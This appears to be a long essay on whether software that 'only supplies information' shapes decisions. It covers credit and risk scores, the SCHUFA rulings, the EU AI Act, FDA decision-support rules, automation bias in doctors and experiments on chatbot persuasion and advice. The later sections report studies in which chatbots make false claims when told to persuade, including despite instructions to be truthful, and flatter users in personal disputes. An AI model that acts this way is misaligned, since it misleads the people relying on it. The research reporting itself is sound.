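Suppose a judge follows the score in 1 case out of 10 and ignores it in the other 9. Reversing every score would then change 10 decisions out of 100, so the score's influence is 0.1. If a bank follows the score in 19 applications out of 20, reversing every score would change 95 decisions out of 100, so the influence is 0.95. Suppose also that when the judge and the bank ignore the score, their decisions still match it 70% of the time.

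| Out of 100 decisions | Judge | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the score | 10 | 95 |
| Settled on other grounds | 90 | 5 |
| Would change if someone reversed the score | 10 | 95 |
| Agree with the score | 10 + 63 = 73 | 95 + 3.5 = 98.5 |

The score has more than nine times as much influence on the bank's decisions as on the judge's. Agreement rates alone understate this difference, since the judge agrees with the score about three quarters as often as the bank does.

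The Dane County trial allows a rough estimate of the recommendation's influence in a real court. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the report and 24.5% with it, so seeing the recommendation removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements. If the judge deferred to it equally often in cases where he would have made the recommended decision anyway, the influence was about 0.19. Because the trial was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.32.

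An average like this can hide differences between defendants. Albright's results suggest, for instance, that a lenient recommendation had less influence when the defendant was Black. In a court system that holds 20,000 bail hearings a year, even a score with an influence of 0.1 changes 2,000 decisions.

The measure also does not show who is free. The bank in the example is as free as the judge, because it could stop using the score tomorrow. Step 2 is true of both, but it defends the judge's provider much better than the bank's. A company that knows its score determines the outcome of 19 applications in 20 can predict the result of a low score almost as well as if it made the decision itself.

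### "Only sending information" at SCHUFA

Banks in Germany use scores from SCHUFA, which collects data on consumers and forecasts how likely they are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives her score as 85.96%, which, taken at face value, means that about one in seven people like her would fail to pay.

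SCHUFA refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also repeated its usual defence that it only sends information and its contractual partners decide. The woman complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who took no action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), using OQ as the woman's pseudonym.

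The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an online lender whose software rejects applications without human involvement. SCHUFA's score was clearly automatic, but SCHUFA had not rejected anyone, so the score was outside Article 22 if the only decision was the bank's.

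The Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The effect on the woman was significant because, as the Wiesbaden judges had found, banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The court concluded that producing a score counts as automated decision-making if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

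The court also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give OQ that information. The bank might have the duty but couldn't fulfil it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls this decades-old arrangement "organised irresponsibility" and describes rejected customers going back and forth between a bank that blames the score and an agency that offers only a non-binding probability.

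This is a strong reply to the information-only argument because it holds even though the bank was free to reject the score. Nobody claimed that SCHUFA forced a lender to refuse OQ, but the score harmed her, and she couldn't choose whether the bank relied on it. Her position resembles that of the Munich publisher whose potential customers read a false AI Overview.

The ruling makes SCHUFA answerable for its scores, but it doesn't make the company pay for refused loans. It also doesn't ban credit scores, since the GDPR allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, people can demand that a human reconsider it, and the court held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide for this too. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide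 whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They had serious doubts, because the relevant German provision covered the use of scores but not their creation.

The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often banks' decisions match the score, not how often the score changes them. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply for a loan and the bank refuses 95 of them. If 40 of those 95 also earn too little to afford the repayments, the bank would have refused them anyway, so the score changed only 55 decisions. That is still far more than in Dane County, but the judgment gives no such figures. The Luxembourg judges took the finding about banks from the Wiesbaden court without testing it.

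### One score, two legal descriptions

Nathan Genicot, writing in Verfassungsblog, welcomes the ruling but points out that it makes a score's status as a decision depend on how the buyer uses it. If one bank rejects everybody below a cut-off and another treats the score as one factor among several, the same woman's score is a decision only at the first bank. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it in other ways. Yet SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how future buyers will use the score.

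Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act is a model for this, because it requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however a lender uses them. Genicot's approach would be much easier to apply than the "draws strongly" test, but agencies would have the same duties even for a score that everyone ignores. That seems acceptable for a duty to explain, but if the duty were to compensate people for refusals, it would make more sense to ask what the score had changed.

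In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled further on explanations in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automatic credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation might tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles the measure of influence above, but varies the facts that go into the score rather than the score itself.

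Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced the question of how later claimants in OQ's position can prove that a bank relied on a score. Four people had demanded more information about their SCHUFA scores, and a higher court in Dresden had largely sided with them. On 21 October 2026 the federal judges set those rulings aside and sent all four cases back for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the right to details of the calculation depends on whether a company bases its contract decision decisively on the score.

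That condition would be almost impossible for a customer to prove, because customers can't see how a bank makes its decisions. Hubrig explains that the judges therefore created a presumption, and calls it the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and the company refuses the contract promptly afterwards, courts will presume the score was the reason. The customer no longer needs the bank's internal documents, and someone else has to show that the refusal had another cause. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, as it would be for the 40 applicants who earned too little. But SCHUFA can ask its business partners how they use its scores much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

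Hubrig mainly objects that the right to a detailed explanation now begins only after the harm is done. A tenant who wants to check the formula before applying for a flat has to wait until a landlord has turned her down. The judges' position is also reasonable, since the GDPR ties this right to automated decisions, and an unused score hasn't yet led to one. But a wrong entry in somebody's file is much easier to correct before the refusal than after it.

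SCHUFA presented the outcome as a success. In the spring of 2026 it had already begun replacing the disputed formula with a new score based on twelve criteria, which it describes as more transparent. A new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection law took effect on 20 November. The four cases concern information that SCHUFA gave in 2023, but the presumption also matters for other agencies' scores, where the same question of proof arises.

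### Which systems "materially influence" a decision?

The EU's AI Act also uses influence as a test, but it asks the question earlier. The Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk and therefore carry duties such as human oversight. Evaluating people's creditworthiness is on the list, and so is assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

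1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files.

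The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, make clear that this exemption usually won't cover a product that provides information. In the Commission's reading, a system avoids material influence only if it has no impact on the substance of the decision, and so none on its outcome. General background information, such as references to the laws that apply to a benefits claim, can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because it "plays a decisive role" in the decision.

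That last claim is too strong as a description of what people do, since judges in Kentucky often rejected specific recommendations. It makes more sense as a rule for providers, who must classify a system before selling it and can't yet know how often customers will follow it. The Commission also writes that a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement may help to show that a task is minor, but it doesn't make a major task minor.

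The degree of influence doesn't matter for scores about people, because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that carries out profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or likely behaviour, as credit scores and reoffending scores both do. The Commission gives the example of a risk assessment system for criminal courts, which remains high-risk because it profiles people. A European court therefore couldn't use results like those from Dane County to show that its system was exempt, however rarely judges followed it. A simple points table might still fall outside the rules if it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

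The Commission's examples also include a business like SCHUFA's, a credit agency that uses AI to produce scores and passes them to others, who decide on loans, housing or phone contracts. The system is high-risk even though the agency and the decision-maker are different companies. This avoids the problem Genicot found in the GDPR ruling, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the score for, not on how a particular bank later uses it.

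Because providers describe their own intentions, a rule that relies on those intentions tempts providers to misstate them. A company could write in its terms of service that nobody may use its score to decide on loans, and then advertise the score to lenders. Under the Commission's draft, such a disclaimer is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. As in the British cases about negligent professionals, the purpose of the information matters more than the company's label for it.

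Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

The draft is least convincing where it exempts summaries. One of the Commission's examples is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who grants or refuses healthcare benefits. The Commission considers this a narrow and preparatory task because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if the official reads only the summary, as most Google users do with AI Overviews, a summary that leaves out one diagnosis could change the outcome just as a low score could.

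## Medical software that informs a doctor who can check it

American law accepts a version of the information-only argument for some medical software if a doctor can check its recommendations. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which normally include software for diagnosing or treating patients. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without prior FDA review. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which uses a test of whether a system materially influences a decision, the American rule allows substantial influence as long as the doctor can see what a recommendation is based on.

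### Four conditions for avoiding regulation

Software must meet four conditions to stay outside the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains them with dozens of examples:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
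3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. To meet the fourth condition, the program names the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's test results match their criteria and points out any missing results. The company also explains in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. A program that analyzes mammograms is a device no matter how much it explains, because it fails the first condition.

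The fourth condition requires a company that wants to avoid regulation to give doctors the means to judge a recommendation. Step 2 of the information-only argument assumes these means exist. SCHUFA's formula would fail a similar test because it is secret.

But the condition covers only what the maker intends and makes possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their product's design lets doctors review its recommendations. It doesn't require companies to show that busy doctors actually review them.

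### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, since replaced, software that gave only one recommendation counted as a device. The law firm Covington notes that developers seemed to need to list several options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA still reads the statute the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the product meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so companies will have to guess which recommendations qualify.

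The old requirement probably protected patients less than it seemed to. The FDA already allowed lists that put the best option first, and the search engine experiments suggest that many people would take the first item.

The FDA kept its strict approach to urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is a device, as is a sepsis alarm. The FDA also still warns about automation bias, which it says includes overlooking a problem because the software didn't flag it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency supports this warning with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. This criticism of the guidance is fair, but much newer evidence exists.

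The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Covington notes that the new guidance contains no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers and doesn't directly address AI. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that consumer tools were spreading, while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The reasoning behind the exemption hardly applies to consumer tools, because most patients can't check a diagnosis as a doctor can.

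### Do doctors catch the mistakes?

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The radiologists had to rate how suspicious each image looked on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

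| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were trained to answer this question and had the image in front of them, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in a supposed AI, not the performance of a real one. They also deliberately built up that trust, though a real product that is usually right would build trust too.

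Explanations didn't solve the problem in another 2023 experiment. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had supposedly led to the prediction, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models on medical second opinions, cites this study as evidence that doctors rely too much on incorrect advice.

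Both experiments predate the language models that doctors use now. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on average, while the doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

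The scores cover all six patients, and half of the recommendations given to the first group were sound. If the whole loss came from the three patients with flawed recommendations, the doctors' scores on those patients fell by about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

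Experience may protect doctors better than a short course. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. This suggests that some specialists do check the AI's output, though the study had too few readers to refute the mammography results.

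As with judges and risk scores, a doctor's agreement with software can make the software look more influential than it is. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used an AI that gave a wrong diagnosis in 120 readings. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of them, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Still, the pathologists had started with the right diagnosis in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they abandoned a right diagnosis in at least three out of ten cases where they had one.

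### When the evidence itself misleads

The fourth condition rests on the assumption that doctors judge a recommendation better when they can see its basis. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

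With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, since no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

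The researchers had told these physicians to assess every source. They did, and the evidence misled them, perhaps because a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it doesn't. A company could satisfy the FDA by displaying its sources and still make some of its mistakes harder to catch. But 48 cases is a small sample, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the quality of the sources, so the more convincing sources may have come with harder questions.

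Better models make fewer mistakes. The physicians saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model that a clinic can run on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly. Higher accuracy helps most patients, but it doesn't show that doctors would catch more of the remaining mistakes. They might catch fewer if the software had rarely been wrong before.

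### Should doctors always check?

A patient whose tumour is correctly diagnosed benefits equally whether her doctor reviewed the guidelines or just believed the computer. Checking can even do harm if the doctor introduces more mistakes than she corrects. Suppose software is right about 95 patients out of 100. A doctor who always follows it will also be right about 95. If she instead checks every answer, and corrects three of the five mistakes but wrongly overrules ten correct answers, she will be right about only 88.

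Doctors sometimes ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. An August 2026 JAMA essay argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having them correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay relies partly on an analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human lowered performance when the AI alone did better than the human alone. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

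Other recent results favour keeping the doctor. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's answers. The cardiologists usually noticed these fabrications, and together with the AI they made fewer errors overall. The right policy probably depends on the task, and will change as the software improves.

If the best policy is to follow the software without checking it, that is a reason both to use it and to stop saying that the doctor decides. A company can't fairly advertise that its software is more accurate than the doctors who check it and then use their review to excuse its mistakes. The American exemption therefore suits useful but fallible software better than software so good that reviewing it wastes time.

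### When "the doctor decides" is true

The doctor must know enough to reach a different answer without the software. A cardiologist reading a cardiac report usually does, while a junior doctor facing a rare skin disease may not. The doctor also needs time. The FDA's exclusion of urgent decisions only partly ensures this, because a doctor with a full waiting room may still have only two minutes for a prescription that could wait until tomorrow.

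The doctor needs evidence she can check against the patient, not just a list of sources. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Writing down her own diagnosis first may help, but it isn't enough. Chanda's physicians did that and still gave up right answers.

Doctors must also be realistically able to disagree with the software. If a hospital makes them justify every recommendation they reject but none that they accept, it gives them a reason to agree. Some clinicians do feel free to ignore the software. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians used an AI adviser in 47% of visits and that some bypassed it when they felt confident. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist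 care transitions* compared doctors' notes in a randomised trial with real patients and found no sign that the doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. That is encouraging, although doctors who never read the assessments would leave the same kind of notes as doctors who read them critically.

Companies can test most of this before relying on it. Chanda and colleagues recommend separately reporting how doctors perform when they disagree with the system and the system is wrong. If a company learns that doctors accept two thirds of the system's mistakes when the sources look convincing, it can foresee the resulting harm and can't reasonably treat the doctor's signature as a safeguard.

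The FDA may eventually take more account of this. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper's approach would base risk partly on what the software does, from "non-directive" output to fully autonomous action, and partly on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Software that only informs could therefore still count as risky if a mistake might kill someone. The paper isn't a proposed rule, but the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

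*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that medical groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Doctors benefit from that position, but it is right about errors that only the maker could have found. It does not excuse a doctor who prescribes penicillin on the software's advice without looking at the allergy on the patient's chart.

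## Experiments on how chatbots persuade and advise

A doctor who doubts her software can examine the patient, but people who ask a chatbot about immigration policy have nothing comparable at hand to check the answer against. When a man asks about a quarrel with his sister, the chatbot has only his side of the story. Researchers have recently run large randomised experiments on how far such conversations change what people believe and do. Some also tested how the change comes about, which matters for step 1 of the information-only argument, the claim that the system only supplies information.

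### Persuading people with facts

The largest experiments are those that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

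effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by about 8 points on average. Everyone could have moved 8 points, or one person in five could have moved 40 and the rest not at all, so the figure doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

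| What the researchers changed | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for training the model | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Another model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage after a model has learnt to predict text, which shapes how it answers. This difference affected persuasion more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was predicted to. Personal information about listeners made the chatbots very little more persuasive, though many people had worried that they would tailor their arguments to each listener's weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of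 political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Telling the model to use facts was the most effective of eight strategies. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested. Among models with commercial post-training, it explained 75%.

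Supplying information was the best way these models had of influencing opinions, which undermines the contrast step 1 suggests between supplying information and influencing the decision. Suppose a council's chatbot gives a resident 20 facts in favour of a new tram line and none against it. The council could truthfully say that the chatbot only supplied information, even though it persuaded her by doing so. The British financial regulator similarly warns that a selection of facts can amount to advice.

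However, the researchers had told these models to persuade, which most companies don't tell their chatbots to do. A chatbot that lists both the costs and the benefits of the tram line also supplies facts, perhaps just as many as one told to persuade. Both provide information, so we need to know what the provider built each one to do.

Persuasive settings also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to give facts and evidence. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

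The false claims were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also stresses that the research doesn't show that false information is more convincing. But a company that makes its chatbot more persuasive can now foresee that the chatbot will probably make more false claims, even if nobody there wants it to lie.

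### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments on real elections. In three of them, Americans, Canadians and Poles talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates for national office. The fourth concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues report that their effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

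Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to change their vote after a shift of 3.9 points, so the shift is not equivalent to 3.9% of the vote. Somebody who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The participants were volunteers who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. This might have made some of them more cooperative and others more suspicious, so it's hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a real campaign.

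Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing positions, "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A provider therefore can't rely on such an instruction to make its chatbot accurate. Accuracy alone wouldn't stop it from misleading people either. David Rand, a senior author of both this research and the British experiments, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

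### Debaters, fundraisers and petitions

People also persuade each other with facts, so one question is whether chatbots do anything new. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

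The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote almost 300 words in under a second. The researchers then forced a model to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Because the researchers imposed the limit, this is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation that the number of claims matters. But they also changed the length and speed of the replies, so we can't be sure which change removed the advantage.

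Listeners could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with people's feeling that they had learnt a lot. This is a serious problem for step 2, because everyone was free to reject the false claims but mostly didn't know which ones they were. They could have looked them up, but few people would check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation.

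Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. In a further experiment by the same team, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm increased the share of the bonus people gave by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI increased it by 21.3.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI led 14,779 British adults to sign petitions. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI that supported the petition increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

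The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. An instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign the petition. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of all the strategies, which included helping people plan the action and building up from small commitments. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A company can't describe getting people to act on opinions they already held as just supplying information.

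The effects on opinion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. So one conversation probably does little to change a person's politics permanently. But people may already have donated or voted by the time the effect fades, and many people talk to chatbots every day.

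All these participants were paid. Hackenburg's team doubts that many people would hold a long political discussion with an AI unpaid, and an advertiser or campaigner would first have to get their attention. Like the experiments with biased search engines, these show what a provider could do with a willing audience, not how often anyone does it. This limitation matters less for people who go to a chatbot for advice, because they have already decided to listen.

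### How many people follow a chatbot's advice?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied whether people follow such advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed any advice from the conversation.

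Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. The figure was 77.7% when the model had information about the person and 73.6% when it didn't. People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% said they followed advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

These figures are self-reported, and someone who reports following advice to walk more may have been planning to do so anyway, just as a judge who agrees with a risk score may not have been influenced by it. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so a large part of the 75.6% may reflect how people usually answer this question. The 16-point gap doesn't measure influence precisely either, because the groups received advice about different things. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which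 is some sign of real influence.

The advice may also have been safer than an ordinary chatbot's, because the researchers' software screened every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, but without the filter about 1 participant in 100 would have received at least one. Because of the filter, we don't know whether people would have followed bad advice as readily.

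Following the advice brought no measurable benefit over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, but the groups did not differ at the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who feel ready to change their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

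A single conversation may be too short to affect anyone's well-being, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on a month-long trial. In that trial, an AI designed to seek a relationship with users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional issues ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

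### Chatbots that agree too much

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models with 2,000 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

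The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a version that affirmed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted this version more and were more willing to use it again.

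People don't seem to recognise the flattery as a bias. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which covers the published version of this research, reports that participants considered the flattering and non-flattering models equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship, which is a favourable judgement worded as an observation.

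The experiment has limits. Everyone in it talked to an AI, so part of the difference may come from the other version's criticism rather than from flattery. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Members of an online forum devoted to judging strangers may be harsher than most human advisers.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a control group received no advice. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People found ChatGPT more sycophantic, but also more trustworthy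 and convincing.

Yet the advice didn't detectably change what people gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount on average, about £36. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would divide the money itself, with no participant to advise, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adjusted its recommendations to the people it was advising.

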